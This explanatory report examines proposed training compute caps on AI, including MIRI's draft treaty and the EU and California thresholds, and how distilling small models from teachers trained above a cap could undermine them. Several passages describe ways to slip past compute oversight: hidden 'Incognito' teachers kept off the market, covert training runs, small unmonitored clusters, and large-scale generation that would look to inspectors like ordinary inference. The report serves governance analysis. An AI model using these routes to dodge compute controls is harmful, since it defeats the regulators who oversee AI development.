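# Teacher models above a training compute cap: where they could come from and what enforcement must cover

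## What does a training compute cap forbid, and where does distillation come in?

A training compute cap is a legal limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such caps since at least 2023, mostly as the core of an international agreement to halt AI development before it produces systems that people cannot control. Distillation is an ordinary engineering technique in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It matters to a cap because the cap applies to the computation used to train a model, while a student can benefit from computation already used to train its teacher.

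### Training, and how to measure it

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers set them through training rather than by hand. Software runs a stretch of text through the model, which produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

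That first large run is called pretraining, and any training after it is called post-training. Much of post-training today is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to a good result. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes post-training as the stage at which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, and it doesn't change the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware or train it further. An open-weight model is one whose developer has released the weights for anyone to download.

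The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. For language models a simple estimate comes close to the true total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, when a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which finds how each weight should change, takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × parameters FLOP for each token.

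### Why the proposals limit computation

People who want a cap care about what a model can do, and they use the amount of arithmetic in its training as a proxy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in human extinction, and they would prefer to limit models by ability. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards is too late if the aim is to prevent the model from ever existing.

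A training run's FLOP total can be calculated from its plan before the run starts. Frontier training also takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors can find and count, unlike ideas. Arms control offers some precedent for a numerical limit. Scher and colleagues point to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

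Training compute becomes a less reliable stand-in for ability as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. Effective compute, the usual measure of this progress, is the computation that a fixed reference method would need to reach the same ability. If the threefold trend held, a run of 10^24 FLOP four years after a cap took effect would have an effective compute of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, measured against the methods of the year the cap began. For this reason, the MIRI draft also restricts research into better training algorithms and allows its technical body to lower the thresholds at short notice.

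Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, gave new evidence of the drift on December 4, 2026, by disclosing that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to algorithms and called compute a less accurate guide to the frontier than outsiders expect. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the figure as bad news for any agreement that relies on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough for dangerous work. The largest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, since McCandlish said only "most". Still, the disclosure is a strong argument against high caps and a much weaker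 one against low caps.

### The MIRI draft and its rivals

Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, member states would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Post-training has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, and it includes any further training of a pre-cap model (one trained before the agreement took effect). Without the lower limit, a developer could train a powerful old model with up to another 10^24 FLOP.

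Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need permission. The developer would report the training code, the training data and the expected FLOP total in advance. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques from an approved list. Developers would not have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the companion text to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that set out MIRI's case, has the same three figures but would allow a run to go ahead if the international agency does not respond or ask for more time within 30 days.

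Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because it is slightly less than the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. They expected models trained below that cap with the algorithms of the time to be safe, and wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

A limit on FLOP is hard to enforce if nobody can monitor the chips, so the draft also limits hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia) would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares the cluster to what a well-funded university lab owns. Together they can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about precision and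 idle time. At that rate, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, 73 days to reach the post-training limit of 10^23, and two years to reach 10^24. A small unmonitored cluster is therefore a slow way to break the main cap, but a wait of ten weeks would do little to stop someone who wants to retrain an existing model.

A draft treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published in 2023 has the same 10^24 FLOP ceiling, with regulation from 10^21 FLOP upwards and a yearly review of both figures. Its prohibition is wider, covering the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of models above the ceiling. It would therefore apply to existing teachers as well as new ones. Miotti (2026) still calls for a prohibition in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, and asks governments to act without waiting for another warning.

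*Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit. It also proposes registration above 10^25 FLOP and a separate inference limit of 10^20 FLOP per second. Its accounting rule adds the teacher's training compute to a distilled model's total. Most of this year's Claude models would fit under the 10^27 cap with a factor of ten to spare, before counting any teacher's compute. A model trained with even 10^25 FLOP would be ten times over the MIRI limit.

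### What the law says now

No universal cap on training compute is in force, either by treaty or in the national law of any leading AI power. Existing laws use FLOP thresholds to decide who must report. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties. MIRI estimates that about 30 models had passed that threshold as of 2025. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a regime of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A developer that crosses one of these thresholds takes on paperwork and scrutiny but may still train a model ten times larger.

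| Proposal or law | Bans training above | Oversight starts at | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | No unmonitored clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | No possession or use of models above the ceiling |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Inference below 10^20 FLOP per second |
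| EU AI Act | No ban | 10^25 FLOP | None on computation |
| California SB 53 | No ban | 10^26 FLOP | None on computation |

Since June, Anthropic has proposed a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish's reason is that a 10^26 FLOP threshold alone can miss capable models.

Legislators are proposing limits on AI development, though not quite a cap on training runs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI in the US Congress, none of them law. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal body set bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computation is an obvious input, so the bill could allow a cap. A California bill would limit the share of its computing power that a leading company may use for AI that builds better AI, but would set no ceiling on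 any single run (*California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI, Require Monthly Safety Reports*, Focal News, 2026). The companies' own promises are looser still. The accord their executives signed at the White House in September 2026 is only "morally binding", and *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) notes that no public authority receives reports or imposes sanctions under it.

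Some newer proposals avoid per-run limits. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests, among other options, that companies devote at least 70% of their computation to serving outside users. Kaplan discusses an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each developer should stop at agreed levels of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later, and for the same reason it would not reflect anything a model learns from a teacher during post-training.

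### How distillation works

Suppose a developer has a small model and wants it to write better software. The developer first collects prompts, perhaps a few hundred thousand programming problems. A program sends each prompt to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the code it returns, along with its reasoning if that is visible. Someone with the teacher's weights can also record the probability it gave to every possible next token. The developer then usually filters the collection, for instance by running the code and throwing away whatever fails.

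The last step is ordinary training on the collected data. Software runs the student over each prompt and the teacher's answer, token by token, and adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more probable. If the teacher's full probabilities are available, the software adjusts the weights to bring the student's whole distribution closer to the teacher's. This process doesn't use the teacher's weights, and the two models can differ in size and design. The developer doesn't have to own the teacher, since paid access over the internet is enough for collecting text.

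An invented but realistic example shows what a cap would count. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters was trained with 10^26 FLOP, and a student with 8 billion parameters learns from 10 billion tokens of the teacher's answers. By the estimate above, training the student on those answers takes 6 × 8 billion × 10 billion, or 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is a twentieth of the level at which the MIRI draft would require a report, and 16 H100s could do it in under nine hours. Generating the answers takes another 2 × 100 billion × 10 billion, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Neither figure includes the 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher. Even if the developer had to pretrain the student from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, the whole project would take about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would require inspectors' approval but stay within the cap.

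The omission follows from how a FLOP limit works. The limit applies to a training run, the student's run is small, and the teacher only performs inference. Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using existing AI, so monitoring under their agreement first determines whether chips are running old models or training new ones. A teacher answering prompts counts as running an old model, which is permitted. They acknowledge that controls on inference would have to be more invasive than what they propose. Running the teacher and training the student therefore each appear to be permitted, but the student may end up with more effective compute than its own FLOP count.

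How much distillation undermines a cap depends on which teachers are available. The worrying case, though perhaps not the only one, is an above-cap teacher, one trained with more compute than the cap allows. Lifland and colleagues reason similarly about the current AI race, arguing that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill from.

Such a teacher could come from four places. One is the stock of pre-cap models. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had released the weights of many of them. An exempt facility, a data center licensed to train above the cap, could legally train new teachers, and the MIRI draft's exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles leave room for this. A non-member state could train a teacher without violating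 the agreement, then offer the model to users or publish its weights. A covert run, a prohibited training run hidden from inspectors, could produce one inside a member state.

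## Does distillation breach a cap only if some teacher exceeds it?

Distillation can defeat the purpose of a training compute cap even when the student model complies with it. A student complies if its own training FLOPs stay within the cap, however capable it becomes. But the cap is meant to prevent anyone from having a model more capable than training within the cap can produce. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, states this purpose as a condition: a compute threshold works only if the models people can train below it stay non-dangerous.

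*Keep the Future Human* adds the teacher's compute to the student's to try to make the letter of the cap match its purpose. Without such a rule, it matters which students comply with the cap but defeat its purpose. The usual answer is those whose teacher exceeded the cap.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind that answer goes like this:

1. Distillation passes on abilities that the teacher already has, and creates none.
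2. If developers trained every available teacher within the cap, the cap already allowed those abilities.
3. A student can therefore be abler than the cap allows only if one of its teachers took more training compute than the cap allows.

*The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, argues that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers reach existing abilities with less computation but doesn't give them higher abilities at 10^25 FLOP.

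On this view, permitted teachers still pose a milder problem. A student of a 10^24 FLOP teacher might come close to the teacher's ability in a run of less than 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would have to report under the MIRI draft. Models would stay below the ceiling on ability, but developers could train models near it on clusters that inspectors never visit.

A teacher above the cap also doesn't guarantee a breach. The regime Barnett describes lets people keep running existing models, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. A student that only copies one of these models adds no new ability. It may still be a bigger problem than its teacher, because it can run on less hardware and gives developers a new base to build on.

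### How much a student takes from its teacher

Distillation usually transfers only part of the teacher's knowledge. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) analyzes the simplest case, in which teacher and student are both linear classifiers, functions that sort inputs into two groups by a weighted sum. The student learns from the teacher's labels on a set of examples. It can acquire only the knowledge those examples expose, and a student with too few parameters can acquire only the part of that knowledge it can represent. Language models are not linear, but the same two limits plausibly apply to them.

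In practice, a teacher with a modest lead may not help a student at all, and distillation can even make the student worse. In one test in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), the teachers' accuracy was 26 to 29 percentage points above the students' on three reasoning tasks. On each task, some of the students did worse after distillation than before it.

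This evidence supports the idea that a student that only imitates its teacher cannot exceed the teacher's abilities. Developers usually also combine several teachers, train the student on a teacher's most careful work, or let the student practice by itself, and any of these could produce an ability that no teacher had.

### Getting more out of permitted teachers

Combining teachers is already routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case with two expert teachers, one trained for reasoning and tasks that use tools, the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The student attempts each task itself. The teacher for that type of task then computes its own probabilities for every token of the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. This is called on-policy distillation because the student learns from its own attempts rather than from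 finished answers. According to *P²-MOPD* (2026), recent technical reports from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Nvidia and Kimi describe using the method with several teachers.

A student made this way is broader than any of its teachers, and sometimes it also surpasses them. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) distilled specialists in mathematics and coding into one student of the same size. It exaggerated the training signal, pushing the student further in the teachers' direction than they had gone themselves, and the student surpassed all of them. Nobody has yet shown that this holds for much larger models or a wider range of specialists. But a FLOP limit on single runs would not by itself prevent a developer from training ten specialists at 10^24 FLOP each and distilling them into one student, which would then draw on 10^25 FLOP of training.

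A teacher trained within the cap can also perform better when run with more inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference might then perform like one trained with 10^27. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate more cautiously that 100 to 1,000 times more inference substitutes for about 100 times more training, after which most abilities level off, though mathematics and coding continue to improve. If a developer trains a student on answers produced with this extra inference, the student may learn to give them with much less, even though every teacher stayed within the cap.

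Generating many samples and keeping only the best takes a lot of compute. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a permitted teacher has 30 billion parameters, and a developer wants 10 billion tokens of its best output. If the teacher generates 1,000 tokens for each one the developer keeps, inference takes 2 × 30 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would need about 14 months. A large monitored data center could finish quickly, and the work would look to an inspector like ordinary use of an old model. Training a student of the same size on the result would take only 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to need reporting. There is some legal precedent for counting the generation stage, since a recital of the EU's AI Act, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, includes synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative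 training compute.

### Learning without a better teacher

The Go program AlphaGo Zero is a striking example of a model improving far beyond its starting point. Ord describes how DeepMind trained it in 2017 from random weights. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, using a search procedure that looked many moves ahead and ran the network thousands of times. Training then brought the moves the network chose without search closer to those it found with search. The improved network made the next round of search stronger, and Ord estimates that this cycle ran for 1,960 rounds. Within three days, the program won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days, by which time the network could play at about the level of a human professional without search.

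The Go system's only teacher was an earlier version of itself, run with more computing time. But the rules of Go settle who won, and most of what people want from a language model has no such test. Ord thinks language models might improve in the same way, but considers it unclear whether they would, or how soon they would stop improving.

Small experiments suggest that models trained on their own outputs stop improving early. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, had a model with 4 billion parameters write short text-editing programs, checked them exactly, and retrained the model on the correct ones over a few rounds. The retrained model solved more problems than the original when each had eight attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 64. Self-training made existing abilities easier to bring out but added no new ones that Strozzi could detect.

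Other tests found a similar leveling off. In *Better, Faster* (2026), two standard self-training methods raised and then lowered a small model's accuracy on medical questions over five rounds, while a third kept raising it by smaller and smaller amounts. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), three small models learn from their joint answers. Their improvement depends on being better at checking answers than at producing them, and it stops as that gap closes unless someone adds new data or a stronger peer.

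Strozzi reports a contrary result, ProRL, in which prolonged reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve problems that the original failed no matter how many attempts it made. ProRL ran for thousands of steps on varied tasks, so it deserves more weight than a few rounds on a single graphics card when predicting what a well-funded developer could do. However, those steps are also training, and all of them would count toward a cap if training were counted honestly.

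The idea of a student that surpasses its teachers is older than today's language models. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt and colleagues, 2018), software agents balanced their teachers' advice against their own success at a task, which allowed them to overtake the teachers. The 42% gain sometimes quoted from this work is the student's gain over an agent trained from scratch, not over its teachers. That is arguably the better comparison for a cap, because whoever set the cap had training from scratch in mind. But it leaves out the compute used to train the student's several expert teachers.

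### What remains of the "only if"

The answer depends on what "capped training can produce" means. If it means the best model a developer could train from scratch in one run under the cap, the "only if" is false. Students trained on the pooled outputs of specialist teachers have already surpassed each of those teachers at small scale, and heavy inference or long practice might take a student further. If it means anything a developer could reach through any series of permitted runs, the "only if" is true but nearly trivial, because every student of permitted teachers then counts as permitted.

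A developer can improve a model without an above-cap teacher, but each gain takes new computation. Some of that is training, which the cap limits, and much of the rest is inference on a scale that needs a large data center. The gains also seem to level off, at least in the small models that researchers have tested. With an above-cap teacher, the developer benefits from the 10^26 FLOP that somebody else used to train it, and needs little more computation than it takes to run the teacher. Removing such teachers would therefore close the route that takes little computation but leave the more demanding ones open.

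### The teacher that never reaches the market

Pistillo and Villalobos write about thresholds that trigger legal duties rather than bans, and they distinguish two ways of using distillation to avoid those duties. In one, a developer reuses a model below the threshold to make a better one that also stays below it, although training a model of that quality from scratch would have crossed the threshold. They estimate that reuse saves up to a factor of ten in computation. Most of the examples behind that estimate involve students that match or approach their teachers, but this method needs a student that surpasses its teacher. For that, they cite savings of two to five times, from work on reusing trained reinforcement-learning agents, so a factor of ten looks too high for this case.

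In the other case, a developer trains a teacher above the threshold, never launches it, and sells only a distilled student that falls below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos call the hidden teacher "Incognito". They argue that whether this works depends on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether they look for models that stay inside the company. Regulators are poorly placed to do either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them rely on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation to get around a threshold.

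Under a ban, the legal position is simpler because training the hidden teacher is already a violation. But enforcement is hardly easier, because an inspector who examines only the products on sale will see a small model with a modest FLOP count and an accurate training log.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. Regulators could apply the full duties to any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, marketed or not. They could also divide the threshold by about ten for every model made through reuse, so a 10^24 cap would become 10^23 for those models. The rule about the teacher's size closely matches the argument above, but regulators can apply it only if they know about a teacher that the developer has every reason to hide. The lower threshold works even if they misjudge the teacher's size, provided they can tell that distillation took place.

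### Above the cap in FLOP, or in ability?

So far "above the cap" has meant a nominal FLOP count. Ability depends on effective compute, which diverges from the nominal count as algorithms and data improve. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis by Scher (2025), compares two open-weight models from the Chinese developer Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The older, Qwen2.5-72B, took several times 10^24 FLOP to train. The newer, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth as much, which would put it inside the MIRI cap, yet it is more capable. Part of its advantage comes from longer reasoning at inference, and the comparison doesn't separate out any help it had from larger teachers. Still, Qwen2.5-72B would count as an above-cap teacher even though distilling from it would add little to a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B.

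How long an old teacher keeps its lead depends on how fast efficiency improves:

years to close the gap = log(teacher's FLOP ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

A teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, using the best methods available when a cap of 10^24 FLOP begins, has a 100-fold compute lead over a model trained at the cap. If training efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the best permitted model catches up after log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years. If efficiency grows 60-fold each year, catching up takes about 1.1 years.

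Serious evidence supports both rates. The threefold figure covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about six times a year from more recent models, and Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% range from two to 50. Scher's analysis measured how fast the smallest training run that reaches a given benchmark score shrinks, including post-training improvements. The median across score levels was 16 times a year and a weighted average was about 60, but single levels ranged from two to almost 30,000. Scher's own forecast is 20.

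| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to close a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2.0 |
| Scher, median | 16× | 1.7 |
| Scher, own forecast | 20× | 1.5 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | 1.1 |

The faster rates probably overstate what would happen under a cap that shut off above-cap teachers. Scher notes that smaller models may catch up quickly because developers train them on data from stronger ones. To the extent that this is true, the 60-fold figure includes the effect of distillation and would be lower without those teachers.

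A fixed cap might also slow progress because some improvements bring larger gains in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two such improvements, the move to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Part of the measured progress therefore came from growing training budgets. However, the supporting experiments were tiny, at most 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI points out that models have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. McCandlish's disclosure about this year's Claude models suggests the same. A rate nearer to three than to 60 seems the safer assumption for a world without above-cap teachers, but nobody has measured it. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate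 that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

If the research restrictions and the list of approved techniques in the MIRI draft worked perfectly, efficiency would stop improving, and a 10^26 FLOP teacher would keep its hundredfold lead for as long as anyone had a copy. A more effective research ban therefore makes it more important to control old teachers.

Lowering the cap has a similar effect. Barnett argues that governments must lower a threshold once developers can train dangerous models beneath it. If efficiency tripled each year and the cap fell to a third of its previous level each year, the abilities of permitted models would stay level and the old teacher would keep its lead. Some models that were lawful when trained would also become above-cap teachers. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP in the first year would be at almost three times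 the new limit in the second.

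## How much can an above-cap teacher add to a student trained within the cap?

A stronger teacher can greatly raise a student's scores on one kind of task, but controlled experiments suggest that it improves general ability much less, by about as much as doubling the student's own training compute. The tenfold figure that Pistillo and Villalobos use comes from older, less controlled comparisons.

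### The tenfold figure

Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments from 2023 in which the best distilled language models matched undistilled ones with 60% less training compute, a factor of 2.5. Their working figure, a reduction of up to tenfold, is based mostly on other examples. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT. Orca, a 2023 model with 13 billion parameters, took about a tenth of the compute of ChatGPT, one of its two teachers.

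The TinyBERT and Orca ratios compare a student with its teacher, but a student can use a tenth of its teacher's computation and also be a good deal worse. Judging a cap requires knowing how much computation it would have taken to reach the student's level of ability without a teacher. The 60% figure measures this, but for models that are small and old by present standards. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure savings.

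### A formula for the student's loss

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, ran experiments to measure how much a teacher adds to a student. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. In one series, they paired each of six teachers with students of different sizes, adjusting the amount of text to hold each student's training compute at one of four levels. In another, they kept the students the same and varied the teachers. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The team measured success by loss on unseen text, where lower is better.

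A teacher's size and training data turned out to affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly are interchangeable if they predict text equally well. The student's loss, S, then follows a formula:

S = T + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

T is the teacher's loss, N the number of parameters in the student, and D the number of tokens it learns from. A, B and the exponents are constants that the researchers fitted to their data. The factor g depends on T and on U, the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on D tokens:

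g = T^(−c) × [1 + (T ÷ (d × U))^(1/f)]^(−k × f)

Here c, d, f and k are also fitted constants. Everything after "T +" in the main formula is the student's shortfall in imitating its teacher. The shortfall shrinks as the student gets more parameters or tokens, so a large student with plenty of data ends up close to its teacher.

A better teacher has a lower T but a higher g, because it is harder for the student to imitate. Past some point, g rises by more than T falls, and improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Where it begins depends on the student's size and how much training it gets. The formula matched measured losses to within about 1%, including those of models stronger than the ones used to fit it.

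With enough text or computation, ordinary training always catches up with distillation, but larger students need more computation to catch up. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of 10^24 FLOP in ordinary training is a model with about 90 billion parameters trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has seen almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, so it has probably passed the point where a teacher helps in pretraining. The larger model may still benefit. Both models are far outside the range of the experiments, so these are only guesses.

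The answer also depends on whether a teacher already exists. The computation behind a student has three parts:

total FLOP ≈ student's training + teacher's inference + teacher's training

Busbridge and colleagues found that when one compute budget had to cover the teacher's training, the teacher's inference and the student's training, ordinary training always gave the student a lower loss than distillation. A developer who wants a single model and has no teacher should therefore not train one just to distill it. If the teacher already exists, the budget no longer has to cover its training, and distillation gives a lower loss until the budget is large enough for ordinary training to match it. In the case most favorable to distillation, the teacher's inference is also excluded, so the budget covers only the student's training. Every developer with access to a teacher is in that position under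 a FLOP cap, because only the student's training counts toward the legal limit.

### What a much stronger teacher is worth

A later experiment lets us express the gain as an amount of compute. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens of web text. They used each teacher to help pretrain the same student, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on 50 billion tokens. The student learned from a mixture of the real text and the teacher's predictions.

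The largest and longest-trained teacher used about 28 times the student's training compute. It raised the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks by an average of 2.8% in relative terms, or little more than one percentage point. A teacher of the student's own size, trained on the same 300 billion tokens, raised accuracy by 4.3%, as did a teacher with 8 billion parameters trained on only 30 billion tokens.

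Lu and Liu also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model without a teacher on larger amounts of text. The best distilled students were about as good as one trained without a teacher on 70 to 90 billion tokens, depending on the measure. The best teachers therefore had the same effect as multiplying the student's compute by 1.4 to 1.8, somewhat less than the factor of 2.5 from 2023.

A teacher that doubled a student's effective training compute would turn a cap of 10^24 FLOP into an effective cap of 2 × 10^24. If training efficiency triples each year, a factor of two equals about eight months of algorithmic progress, and a factor of ten equals about two years. Students much larger than 1.7 billion parameters might gain more, if the pattern Busbridge and colleagues found continues at larger sizes.

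### Reasoning

These results describe students trained on a fixed body of text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in on-policy distillation the training text changes as the student improves, because the student writes it.

In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested distillation in mathematics with five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They made a teacher from each model through reinforcement learning on 14,800 problems. Each teacher then taught students of all five sizes that had not had this training. On held-out problems, the largest student scored 77.7% when taught by the smallest teacher and 87.3% when taught by the largest. The smallest student scored 40.8% with the 3-billion-parameter teacher, but only 37.7% with the 14-billion-parameter one.

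Their formula for the student's best result is:

student's error rate ≈ 0.97 × (student's size)^(−0.30) × (teacher's size)^0.27 × (teacher's error rate)^0.95

Sizes are in billions of parameters, and a teacher larger than the student counts as the same size as the student. On this account, making the teacher larger than the student adds nothing, and the smaller of two teachers with equal scores is better. Students with a teacher of their own size finished within half a percentage point of models of that size trained directly with reinforcement learning. The teacher seems to have replaced the student's own trial and error without raising the performance the student could reach.

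Other evidence is mixed. *ForkLeft* (2026) distilled ordinary language models into diffusion models, which fill in a passage over several passes instead of writing it token by token. A student with 4 billion parameters gained an average of 2.9 points from a teacher of similar size and 4.9 points from the strongest teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with no sign of leveling off. But that teacher uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it may be easier to imitate than its total size suggests. In *ViCuR* (2026), a student with 2 billion parameters was trained on geometry problems with pictures. It gained 3.35 points from a teacher four times its size and 4.80 points from self-distillation, where the teacher was a copy of the student.

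A compact model that has had far more training than the student may be as useful a teacher as a much larger one. Busbridge and colleagues would expect teachers with equal loss to be equally useful, whatever their size. Lu and Liu confirmed this for text like the training data, but on other text smaller teachers often helped more than their loss would suggest. Either way, a teacher's total FLOP is a poor guide to how much a student can learn from it.

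### Agents

The largest gains come when a student learns to work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. The teacher's outputs are then trajectories, which are records of whole attempts at a task. *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) collected 207,489 trajectories of two open-weight teachers, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, working on real software projects. The teachers themselves generated about 6.8 billion tokens.

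The students were versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model small enough to train within the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3.5-122B was probably above the cap. It uses about 10 billion parameters per token, so it would have passed the cap after training on 17 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model released this year.

The tests, from the SWE-bench family, give a model real bug reports and run each project's own checks on the model's fixes. The scores below are for students working without written-out reasoning, which they learned from Qwen3.5-122B.

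| Student | Test | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 51.6% | 61.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.5% | 57.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Pro | 28.4% | 36.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | SWE-bench Verified | 22.0% | 56.0% | 72.0% |

The students closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap to their teacher. The general-purpose model gained the most on SWE-bench Verified because the coding model was already good at such work. The students' starting scores may already reflect help from earlier teachers.

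Practice alone might have produced some of the gain. Ahmad and colleagues list, for comparison, results for two models built on Qwen3-32B and tested with the same agent software. DeepSWE, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-Lego, which was trained to imitate expert trajectories, scored 52.6%. SWE-Lego is newer and learned from different tasks, so the teacher may not account for all ten points. Developers can also combine the two methods. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score to 63.5% by following imitation with reinforcement learning.

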